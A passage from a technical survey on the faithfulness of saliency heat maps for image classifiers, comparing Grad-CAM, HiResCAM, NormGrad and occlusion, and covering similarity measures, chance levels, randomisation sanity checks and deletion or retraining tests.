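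| Class | Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 variant | Grad-CAM, ResNet-34 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| Cat | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 |

HiResCAM's distance of 0 for every class follows from the proof, since the exact map is the HiResCAM map. In the experiment, Grad-CAM's distance was above zero for all 20 classes in both networks, with the largest values for airplanes. The size of the error is hard to judge from these figures, because an L2 distance grows with the number of positions compared.

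Grad-CAM, the less exact method, was slightly better than HiResCAM at outlining objects. Draelos and Carin turned the heat maps into outlines, using the best threshold for each method, class and network, and compared them with hand-drawn outlines. They measured intersection over union, the area the two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. Grad-CAM scored 29.4% and HiResCAM 28.9% with the DenseNet variant, and 31.8% and 29.1% with the ResNet variant. They also had 42 crowd workers compare pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For dogs, 71% of the answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% the HiResCAM map. For potted plants, 22% called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 68% the HiResCAM map.

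Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use overlap with the object to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a classifier recognises trains by the tracks, a correct heat map highlights the tracks and scores badly on overlap. Their argument is convincing, and it also explains why Grad-CAM's fault went unnoticed, because averaging the gradient spreads the heat over more of the object, which looks like an improvement. They also show chest scans in which HiResCAM highlights the lungs for a lung abnormality while Grad-CAM highlights the heart or the body wall, which could lead a reader to think the classifier relied on the wrong organ.

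### NormGrad and the earlier layers

HiResCAM keeps the signs of the activations and gradients. NormGrad, by Rebuffi and colleagues, keeps only their sizes, so it is the most literal way to look for regions that are both activated and sensitive.

Their starting point is training. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient of the training loss with respect to those weights is a sum with one term per position. Let a(p) be the list of activations at position p across the feature maps, and g(p) the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs there. For a layer with 1 by 1 filters, the term for position p is the matrix g(p)a(p)ᵀ, whose entries are all the products of one derivative and one activation. NormGrad takes the overall size of that matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals

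M(p) = ‖g(p)‖ ‖a(p)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the norm, or length, of a list of numbers. The map shows how much each position would contribute to changing the weights in a training step. To use it at a place in the network where there is no such layer, Rebuffi and colleagues imagine inserting one that passes its input through unchanged.

The map is zero wherever the activation or the gradient is zero, so it can be high only where both norms are substantial. In the 2 by 2 example, using the gradient of the score gives 0 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. The top left is zero despite its strong activation, and the bottom left is zero despite its sensitivity because it is inactive. The bottom right has a value of 2 even though it counts against the class, because norms have no sign.

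With several feature maps, NormGrad can highlight a position that is activated through one feature and sensitive through another. For example, if a position has activations of 5 and 0 in two feature maps and derivatives of 0 and 5, the activations and the derivatives each have a norm of 5, so NormGrad gives 25. The HiResCAM value is 0, because the active feature has no effect on the score and the influential feature is absent.

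With global average pooling, the gradient norm at the last feature maps is the same at every location, so NormGrad becomes a constant times the activation norm. Changing the class rescales the map but cannot move its peak. Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge that NormGrad is less class-selective than other methods. They offer a variant that multiplies activations and gradients feature by feature and keeps only the positive products before taking the norm.

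The Pointing Game compares the methods by counting how often the brightest point of a heat map falls on the object in question, or within 15 pixels of it. These results cover all the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and use the best single layer for each method.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 86.6% |
| Linear approximation | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4% | 86.0% |
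| NormGrad | 84.6% | 81.9% |

Grad-CAM and the linear approximation should be almost identical at the last layer of ResNet-50, because the network ends in global average pooling. VGG-16 doesn't, so the two formulas differ there, but their scores are still only 0.2 points apart. Averaging the gradient may give the wrong contribution for each position but rarely move the brightest point off the object.

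Grad-CAM gets much worse at earlier layers. With ResNet-50, its Pointing Game score was lower at every earlier layer than at the last convolutional one, and at most layers it was below the 69.6% that comes from always pointing at the centre of the picture. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to early features containing less information about the class. When they trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's features, its accuracy generally rose with depth. Early features such as edges respond to cats and dogs alike, so their activations can't separate the two animals. The gradient could, because it may be large at the cat and small at the dog, but Grad-CAM loses this difference by averaging the gradient over the picture and applying the same weights to both. Methods that keep a separate gradient for each position don't have this problem.

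At an early layer, a strongly activated region may just be one with many edges. The positions that matter for a particular class can be a small part of that region, and only the gradient identifies them.

### Heat where the picture cannot affect the output

A direct way to test a heat map is to build a network whose output cannot depend on part of the image, then check whether the map highlights that part. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) does this first in theory and then with a trained network.

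The theoretical network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a rectified linear unit, max pooling and one linear layer that produces the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues set to zero all the linear weights attached to the lower half of the pooled feature maps. Apart from a strip near the boundary, the lower half of the picture then has no effect on the score. They drew the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, as at the start of training. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) is at least

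((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖

Here the feature maps are h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after it, and m is the image patch under the filter at (i, j). The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, in the lower half as well as the upper half.

The proof starts with Grad-CAM's weight for each feature map, which is an average of the linear weights and so is a random number with mean zero. With the filters held fixed, the weighted sum of the activations at a position is therefore normally distributed around zero, with a variance that grows with the squared activations there. Grad-CAM then replaces negative sums with zero, which leaves a positive mean proportional to the standard deviation of the original sum. Finally, the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, to show that the squared activations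 are rarely too small when there are many filters.

The theorem describes averages over random networks. In any single network, a position with some activation lights up with probability one half. Its expected brightness depends only on the content of the patch, so on average the Grad-CAM map of an untrained network shows where the picture is bright, whether or not the score depends on that place. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the theorem's main limitation is that it covers only untrained networks, and the experiment addresses this.

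For the experiment, they modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps formed a 14 by 14 grid. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed at zero every weight attached to the lowest 9 of the 14 rows. The 5 remaining rows draw on pixels well below their own place in the grid, so only the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows (24%) cannot influence the output. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the fixed zeros. The loss was probably so small because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

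They then made two sets of 100 pictures, with one picture per animal class in each set. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. This leaves an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another of the same kind. They then cropped the picture so that one animal lay mostly in the part without influence. Each heat map's score is the norm of its values in that part as a percentage of the norm of the whole map, so a correct map would score 0.

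| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A completely uniform map would score √(54/224) × 100, or about 49, because the scores are not percentages of the heat. Grad-CAM therefore puts clearly less heat in the bottom part than an even spread would. The scores vary a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. The test is also demanding, because an animal of the predicted class is deliberately placed where the feature maps will respond to it. The fault might be less visible in ordinary photographs with little at the bottom.

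Choosing the weights more carefully did not solve this problem. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure how the score reacts to large changes, and Opti-CAM searches for the weights that best preserve the class score when the map serves as a mask. All three still apply one weight to each whole feature map. If a fur detector matters at the top of the picture, it gets a high weight, so the explanation also highlights its response to the second animal at the bottom. Eigen-CAM, which takes the dominant pattern in the activations and uses no class information, did worst.

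HiResCAM avoids this mistake because the gradient is zero in the 9 disconnected rows, so the product of gradient and activation is zero there too. But it makes the opposite mistake by leaving the lowest 61% of the picture blank in its enlarged map, although only 24% has no influence on the score. The pixels in between, about 37% of the picture, can affect the score through features in the upper rows, but HiResCAM cannot highlight them. The guarantee that Draelos and Carin proved concerns positions in the last feature maps, which correspond only roughly to places in the picture. This network also has several fully connected layers, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

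Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, but the definitions of both methods imply that they give exactly zero to any pixel the output doesn't depend on. The derivative with respect to such a pixel is zero for every input, including each noisy copy in SmoothGrad and each point on the path in Integrated Gradients. LayerCAM should pass too, since it weights each position by the gradient there, though its map would have the same oversized blank area as HiResCAM's.

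This particular fault can't occur at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, because the pooling gives every position the same weight, so no part of the grid can be disconnected. The results are therefore a warning about using Grad-CAM in networks like VGG-16, or at earlier layers of any network.

### Large activations on empty background

In vision transformers, very strong activations can appear on image patches with almost nothing in them. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the patch tokens in the large model DINOv2 had roughly ten times the usual norm, mostly on uniform background patches that resembled their neighbours. These tokens held less information than others about their own patch and more about the whole picture, and Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model uses them as storage. When they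 trained models with a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, the patch tokens no longer had these large norms, and ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (84.3% without registers and 84.8% with them for DINOv2). *DINOv3* (2025) reports the same large norms in a model with 7 billion parameters, where four registers also removed them. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got a similar result without retraining by moving the activity of the few neurons that create the large values to one added token. This left the accuracy of two OpenCLIP models unchanged at 76.4% and 71.3%, but setting those neurons to zero in the smaller model reduced its accuracy by about 20%. The output therefore depends heavily on the large values being present, but very little on which patch they are in. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive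 Activations in Large Language Models*, found that language models also have a few enormous activations, which stay nearly constant whatever the input. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting them to zero severely harms performance, while replacing them with their average does not. The content of the large-norm tokens in vision models is still disputed, since *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) finds mainly background structure and texture in them instead of a summary of the whole picture. On either account, a heat map of activation norms would highlight a piece of background whose own content the model may barely need.

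## How is agreement between two maps measured?

Two heat maps of the same picture agree if their high values fall in the same places. To measure this, a researcher lists the values of both maps at the same positions and then chooses a measure of similarity. Both steps affect the result, as does the definition of sensitivity.

### Preparing the maps

Both maps should explain the same output. If one uses the class score and the other uses the probability, part of any mismatch comes from the other classes' scores, which also affect the probability. With global average pooling, the gradient at the last feature maps is the same at every position, so it can't be correlated with an activation map. Sensitivity then has to be measured at the pixels, at an earlier layer, or with a large change such as occlusion.

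The maps usually differ in resolution. For a 224 by 224 picture, the last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 positions, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. To match the resolutions, a researcher can enlarge the activation map or average the sensitivity map over each block of 32 by 32 pixels. Averaging is usually better, because enlarging adds no information and leaves the sensitivity map's scattered detail in the comparison.

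A colour picture has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common rule of keeping the largest absolute value. If the derivatives are −2, 1 and 1, this rule gives 2, but adding them gives 0. For Integrated Gradients, adding the channel values makes more sense because it preserves the total contribution.

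Measured agreement also depends on whether the sensitivity map keeps its signs. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, but a signed sensitivity map can, and a pixel with a strongly negative derivative then ranks last even though the output is very sensitive to it. Absolute values are therefore suited to testing whether activated regions are sensitive, and signed contributions to testing whether they support the class. Absolute values should be taken before any averaging over blocks, because positive and negative derivatives otherwise cancel.

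Rescaling the maps to a common range does not affect measures based on correlation or ranking, but it can greatly change structural similarity.

### Correlation, overlap and structural similarity

Pearson's correlation between maps A and B, with values aₚ and bₚ at position p and means ā and b̄, is

r = Σₚ (aₚ − ā)(bₚ − b̄) / √(Σₚ (aₚ − ā)² × Σₚ (bₚ − b̄)²)

Pearson's correlation is high when two maps rise and fall in proportion, but a few extreme values can dominate it. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values. This removes the influence of extreme values, but the order of the dimmest background positions then counts as much as the order of the brightest ones.

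Top-k overlap takes the k positions with the highest values in each map and gives the fraction of those k positions that the two maps share. Intersection over union divides the number of shared positions by the number of positions marked in either map. For two masks of equal size with overlap o, it equals o/(2 − o), so it gives the same information on a different scale. Both measures ignore everything below the cut-off and count a miss by one cell the same as a miss by the width of the picture.

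These measures can give very different results for the same two maps. For example, suppose one invented map has the values 100, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 at ten positions, and another has 100, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Pearson's correlation is 0.99 because both maps have the same large peak. Spearman's is −0.45 because the other nine values are in opposite order. The top 20% of each map is two positions, and the maps share one of them, so the overlap is 50% and the intersection over union is 0.33.

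The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed for comparing photographs. It slides a small window over both maps and computes, at each place,

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean in the window, σ² the variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two maps. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is the SSIM. It rewards maps with the same local brightness, contrast and pattern, so it picks up shapes that the other measures ignore.

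Where both maps are nearly flat, the variances and the covariance are close to zero, so the constants bring the second factor close to C₂/C₂ = 1. Two mostly dark maps therefore get a high SSIM for their shared darkness. With the customary C₂ = (0.03 × range)², even two unrelated noise maps have an expected second factor of about 0.82 if their standard deviation is 1% of the range, compared with about 0.04 if it is 10%. A single extreme pixel that stretches the range and makes the rest of the map faint can therefore raise SSIM without any real agreement.

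### Chance levels

Unrelated maps have an expected correlation of zero, but their masks still overlap by chance, so an overlap score means little unless the mask size is known. If each mask covers the top 20% of pixels, the masks for unrelated maps share on average 4% of the picture, which is 20% of each mask. Together they cover 36% of the picture, so the intersection over union is 4/36, or 0.11. If each mask covers the top half, it is 0.33.

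The spread around these expected values depends on how many separate values the maps contain. A 7 by 7 map enlarged to 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels but only 49 separate values. For n independent values, the standard error of a rank correlation around zero is 1/√(n − 1).

| Two unrelated maps | 49 independent values | 50,176 independent values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the rank correlation | 0.14 | 0.004 |
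| Expected overlap of the top 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Standard deviation of that overlap | 11 points | 0.4 points |

A rank correlation of 0.1 is less than one standard error from zero with 49 values, but more than 22 standard errors from zero with 50,176. Treating every pixel as an independent observation therefore makes almost any correlation statistically significant. Even 49 overstates the number of independent observations, because neighbouring cells in a deep layer depend on overlapping parts of the image.

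One remedy is to compare blocks instead of pixels. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* to find out whether a classifier relies on a misleading cue, such as signs of gender when predicting hair colour. They averaged each heat map over blocks of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 pixels, ranked the blocks, took each block's median rank over all test pictures and correlated these rankings between networks. To test significance, they shuffled the blocks 10,000 times.

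Blocks don't fully solve the problem. A 224 by 224 picture has 196 of the larger blocks, four times the number of separate values in a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map. Shuffling also breaks up the smooth patches in a map, so the shuffled rankings look less alike than two unrelated smooth maps would. Achara and colleagues also resampled the test pictures to get confidence intervals, which is safer because separate pictures are much closer to independent than neighbouring blocks. A researcher can compare activation and sensitivity the same way, by computing one correlation per picture and judging the average by how much the correlations vary between pictures.

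### Smooth maps and centred objects

Two unrelated maps are more likely to have a large positive or negative correlation by chance if they are smooth. A map made of a few broad patches may have only about ten independent areas, which gives the correlation a standard error of 0.33. Correlations of 0.4 or −0.4 can then easily occur by chance.

Centred objects raise the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two methods favour the middle of the picture because the subject is usually there, and each independently marks a random half of the central 40%. Each mask covers 20% of the picture, and on average the two share half their pixels, which gives an intersection over union of about 0.33. If masks of the same size were placed at random over the whole picture, they would share a fifth of their pixels, and the intersection over union would be about 0.11.

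Three controls help to separate these effects from real agreement:

- **Shifted maps.** Moving one map sideways or up and down, with the part that leaves one edge re-entering at the other, preserves its smoothness but breaks the alignment. A 7 by 7 grid has only 48 such shifts, so the smallest possible p-value for one picture is 1/49, or 0.02. Shifting also moves the centre of the map, so it doesn't control for centred objects.
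- **Maps from other pictures.** Comparing the activation map of one picture with the sensitivity maps of others preserves both smoothness and the preference for the centre. If the correlation is 0.5 within pictures and 0.4 between them, most of the agreement has nothing to do with the particular picture.
- **Randomised networks.** Comparing maps from a network with random weights preserves the picture and the architecture but removes what the network learned.

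A partial correlation can serve a similar purpose by removing from both maps whatever a third map predicts and correlating what remains. Achara and colleagues took the third map from a network trained on balanced data, but one could instead use the average map over many pictures to remove the bias towards the centre.

### Randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made it standard to test heat maps on randomised networks. The test checks whether a heat map changes when randomising the network erases what it learned. If the map doesn't change, it can't show what the network learned.

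"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares a trained network's heat map with the maps it produces after its weights are replaced with random ones. It measures agreement using Spearman's correlation, with and without taking absolute values. For Inception v3, it also uses the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a measure of whether the edges in the two maps run in the same directions. The Inception weights were randomised cumulatively in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and the new map was compared with the original after each step. The paper repeats the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and also tries randomising one layer at a time.

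The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change, no matter how many layers were random. In another example, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map of a hand X-ray for a trained network and one with completely random weights.

The measures disagreed for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the maps still looked like the originals, with the outline of a bird visible. SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values were consistent with this similarity, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

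The discrepancy comes from the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) in Integrated Gradients, which stays the same when randomising the weights scrambles the gradient. With a black baseline, this factor is zero in the black background of a handwritten digit, so both networks' maps are zero there. Elsewhere, the signs become close to random, which destroys the signed correlation, but the absolute values still follow the shape of the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by leaving out the multiplication, which roughly halved the SSIM between maps before and after randomisation. The rank correlation was near zero with or without it.

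In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The values in the Integrated Gradients maps again changed sign, but the maps kept the visible shape of the picture.

Random networks can produce convincing maps because convolution responds to edges even without training. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has one 3 by 3 filter, a rectified linear unit and a sum over all positions. The derivative with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to nearby units that are on. In a uniform area, the same units are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of on and off units changes, so the edge shows up in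 the gradient map whatever the weights are. An activation map and a sensitivity map may therefore agree only because both follow edges.

Adebayo and colleagues also estimated chance agreement by comparing real heat maps with random noise. Over 50 pictures, the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures. However, the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, so these values don't show how much smooth maps would agree by chance. The SSIM results suggest that this could be a problem. Grad-CAM's scores stayed near the top with those of the two guided methods that failed, although Adebayo and colleagues say that Grad-CAM passed. Its maps are smooth and often have large dark areas, which raise SSIM scores.

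### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures can determine the result. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map for a trained network also highlights it. The two maps then agree even though nothing is wrong with the method. ImageNet pictures may have the same problem because they often show one centred object.

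They therefore built tasks where the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task. The gradient map and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph when applied to this network, but highlighted both photographs when applied to a random one. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation passed the test it had failed before. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it's enough to show that failing the original test doesn't prove a method's maps are independent of the network.

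*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises two further objections. The first is that noisy maps pass these checks too easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues prove that, if the covariance between the two maps can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise. Gradient maps are noisy, so they score well partly for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

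Their second objection bears directly on activated regions. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact, so the same places remain highly activated. Suppose every activation in a strong region is at least K times as large as any in a weak region, and a neuron combines them with random weights of mean zero. The probability that the strong region contributes a positive amount and the weak region contributes at least as much is then no more than

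1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π

where γ is the square root of the number of weak activations divided by the number of strong ones. With K = 10 and equal numbers, this is about 3%. With 100 weak activations for every strong one, it rises to 25%. In most cases the strongly activated region still dominates, although the weights are meaningless.

This result concerns contributions, which include the activation as a factor, and doesn't imply that the gradient is larger in the activated region. An activation map and a contribution map should therefore agree somewhat even in a network with random upper layers, and only agreement beyond that level is evidence about the effect of training.

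Skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, further weaken the randomisation test. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar. They also found that Guided Backpropagation, despite failing the test, did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding regions whose removal lowered the output.

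Binder and colleagues conclude that randomising a model's weights can show whether a map depends on them at all, but that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass it. That seems right, and the test is still useful for producing control maps.

### Gradient or occlusion?

As a reference for sensitivity, the gradient takes the least compute, because one backward pass gives a value for every pixel. An occlusion map needs a separate forward pass for each position of the mask, but it measures the effect of a change large enough to remove a feature from the image.

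The size of the mask can greatly change the map. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes. The map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. A small square may hide one ear of a dog, but the network can still identify the dog from the other ear and the face.

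In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a square mask 10 pixels wide covers 0.2% of the area and one 90 pixels wide covers 16%. The larger mask hides almost eight cells of a 7 by 7 grid at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also produces a smoother map, and smoother maps have a wider spread of chance correlations. A study that uses occlusion should therefore report several mask sizes, since a single size might be the one that happened to agree best.

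Ancona and colleagues give an example in which the references disagree. For a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients assigned high values to the empty space in the middle, while the map made by removing one pixel at a time did not. They then removed pixels cumulatively, in each map's order. The output at first changed faster with the single-pixel map, but after about 20 pixels it changed faster with Integrated Gradients. The middle pixels have a large effect on the output only when many of them are changed together.

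### Deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n

Cumulative removal can also test an activation map without a second map. A deletion curve records the class score or probability as pixels are removed, starting with the brightest in the heat map. If the activated regions are the ones the output depends on, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the brightest pixels first, so a quick rise and a large area are good. Both curves use only the map's ranking of the pixels, and the usual chance level is the curve for a random order.

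Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, also tests the values. A map has this property if, for every set T of n pixels,

Σ Cᵢ over the pixels in T = S(x) − S(x with the pixels in T set to zero)

where Cᵢ is the map's value at pixel i. In other words, the values in any group of n pixels must add up to the drop in the class score when that group disappears. When n is the total number of pixels, this is completeness with a zero baseline.

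No map can meet this condition for every n unless the network behaves linearly. For example, a function might return the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the map must assign 1 to each input. But setting both to zero also lowers the output by 1, so the two assigned values must add up to 1, not 2.

Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method meets the condition that a map's values over any n pixels sum to the change in output when those pixels are removed. For each picture and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and computed Pearson's correlation between the sum and the change in output. They averaged the correlations over 1,000 samples per dataset, with n running from 1 to about 80% of the inputs. Maps made by removing one feature at a time best predicted the effect of removing small sets, but their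 correlation fell as n grew, and Integrated Gradients better captured the joint effect of many features. With Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a pixel's effect was positive or negative.

The paper that introduced Sensitivity-n left out Grad-CAM because it doesn't apply to every kind of network, but the test is easy to adapt to a feature grid. With global average pooling, the score is linear in the last convolutional layer's activations, so CAM divided by the number of positions satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n at that layer. This isn't guaranteed when the corresponding pixels are removed instead, because the effect of that change passes through all the nonlinear layers below.

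### Masked pictures and retraining

Bastings and Filippova's objection to the grey square applies to every test that removes pixels. Wang and colleagues point out that it's hard to tell how much of a drop comes from the missing feature and how much from the disturbance.

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) evaluated heat maps for a VGG-16 network on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, and included a random map for comparison.

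| Heat map | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 2.79 | 2.47 |
| Random | 3.57 | 1.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.84 | 1.85 |
| Occlusion | 5.21 | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.96 | 1.25 |

The random map scored better than Grad-CAM++ and occlusion on both measures, and better than Integrated Gradients on one. This is probably because a random order scatters the damage over the whole picture, while a smooth map removes one compact area and leaves the rest looking natural. A fairer chance level for a smooth map would be a shifted copy of it, which removes an area of the same shape somewhere else. The two measures' disagreement over Integrated Gradients is typical. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) notes that methods commonly pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others.

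Binder and colleagues disturbed the picture less by replacing patches of 8 or 15 pixels with patches from a blurred copy, which removes texture but preserves the colours. They accept that another replacement would give different measurements. Filling a region with a single colour can also add false evidence. Boggust and colleagues warn that black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, so a black mask may look like one.

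Remove and retrain (ROAR) addresses the objection more thoroughly. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a uniform value in every training and test picture, trains a new network on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Because the new network was trained on masked pictures, they are no longer unusual inputs. If its accuracy falls further than it does after removing the same number of random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels contained information that matters for the task.

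ROAR measures the accuracy of the retrained network, but the map was meant to explain the original one. If the original network recognised trains by the tracks, a correct map leads ROAR to remove the tracks. The retrained network can then learn to recognise the carriages and lose no accuracy, so the correct map gets a bad score. The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area, for example if a method always removes a dog-shaped area from pictures of dogs. Finally, ROAR needs a training run for every method at every share of removed pixels, so testing four methods at five shares takes 20 runs. The result is an average for each method over a dataset, which doesn't show whether the map for any particular picture is right.

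## How strongly do activation maps and sensitivity maps correlate in practice?

In the most direct measurement, activation maps and sensitivity maps agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.25 between Grad-CAM maps and occlusion maps of the same pictures. Some studies report correlations above 0.9 between heat maps, but those are mostly between two contribution methods, and they come from networks that don't classify images.

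### Grad-CAM against occlusion

The 0.25 figure comes from the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each image's occlusion map and each of several heat maps, then averaged the correlations over 2,510 validation images from PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Heat map | Average rank correlation with occlusion | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 | 6.8% |
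| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 6.5% |
| c-MWP | 0.220 | 4.8% |
| CAM | 0.208 | 4.3% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 | 2.8% |

The method called c-MWP passes probabilities down from the class to the layers below it, so that units compete for a share.

Selvaraju and colleagues take these results as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the older methods. They reason that a completely faithful explanation would describe the whole network, which nobody could read, so a heat map should at least match how the network behaves on inputs close to the image being explained. Occlusion measures that behaviour directly, and Grad-CAM matched it better than the older methods did.

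That is a reasonable argument for preferring Grad-CAM to Guided Backpropagation, but it is weak evidence that activated and sensitive regions coincide. With a rank correlation of 0.254, a linear fit to one map's ranking would explain about 6% (0.254 squared) of the variance in the other's. If the values of the two maps followed a joint normal distribution, the top fifths of the maps would share about 31% of their positions at this correlation, compared with 20% for unrelated maps.

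The correlation of 0.254 is an average, and Selvaraju and colleagues don't report how much it varied between pictures, so its square, about 6%, may understate the average squared correlation. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the average squared correlation would be about 15%, with strong agreement in some pictures and none or the reverse in others. The standard error of the average correlation would still be only 0.006, so that average is almost certainly above zero. The comparison included no maps from other pictures, so we don't know how far the average exceeds the level that smooth maps and centred objects produce on their own.

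The caption of the paper's opening figure, which shows a cat and a dog, describes the Grad-CAM maps as very similar to the occlusion maps. They may well be similar for that picture, but the average correlation is only 0.254, so most pictures can't show such close agreement.

### What the 0.25 leaves open

Selvaraju and colleagues don't give the mask size they used for the correlations. For their example pictures, they tried square masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. A mask 35 pixels wide would cover the area of almost five cells in Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid.

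The coarse mask may also explain some of the ranking in the table. Guided Backpropagation produces detail too fine to measure with a patch of this size. Multiplying Grad-CAM by that detail, which gives Guided Grad-CAM, raised the correlation by only 0.007.

The occlusion maps in the paper's appendix distinguish regions where masking lowers the score from those where it raises it. If the correlations used the same signed maps, the 0.254 correlation measures whether activated regions support the class, which is closer to contribution than to sensitivity.

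CAM's lower correlation is hard to interpret because CAM needs a modified, retrained VGG-16 and so probably ran on a different network. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the methods locate objects on ImageNet, the modified network misclassified 33.40% of the images and the original 30.38%. They don't say which network they used for each correlation, or whether the occlusion map for CAM came from the modified network or the original.

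On the same network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM is the CAM map with its negative values set to zero. The gap between 0.208 and 0.254 can therefore come only from that step or from a difference between the networks. Setting negative values to zero could raise a rank correlation because it gives all the background positions the same rank instead of ordering them by small differences. So the gap isn't evidence that Grad-CAM's gradients locate sensitive regions better than CAM's weights do.

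If the occlusion map did come from the modified network, 0.208 is surprisingly low. In such a network, the CAM value at a position is proportional to the drop in the score when all the activations there are removed. CAM would therefore predict occlusion well if masking pixels had the same effect as removing the features above them. But a grey square changes the features at many positions, because each feature draws on a large area of the picture, and it adds four edges that the network may respond to. CAM can therefore describe the last layer exactly and still predict the effect of masking pixels poorly.

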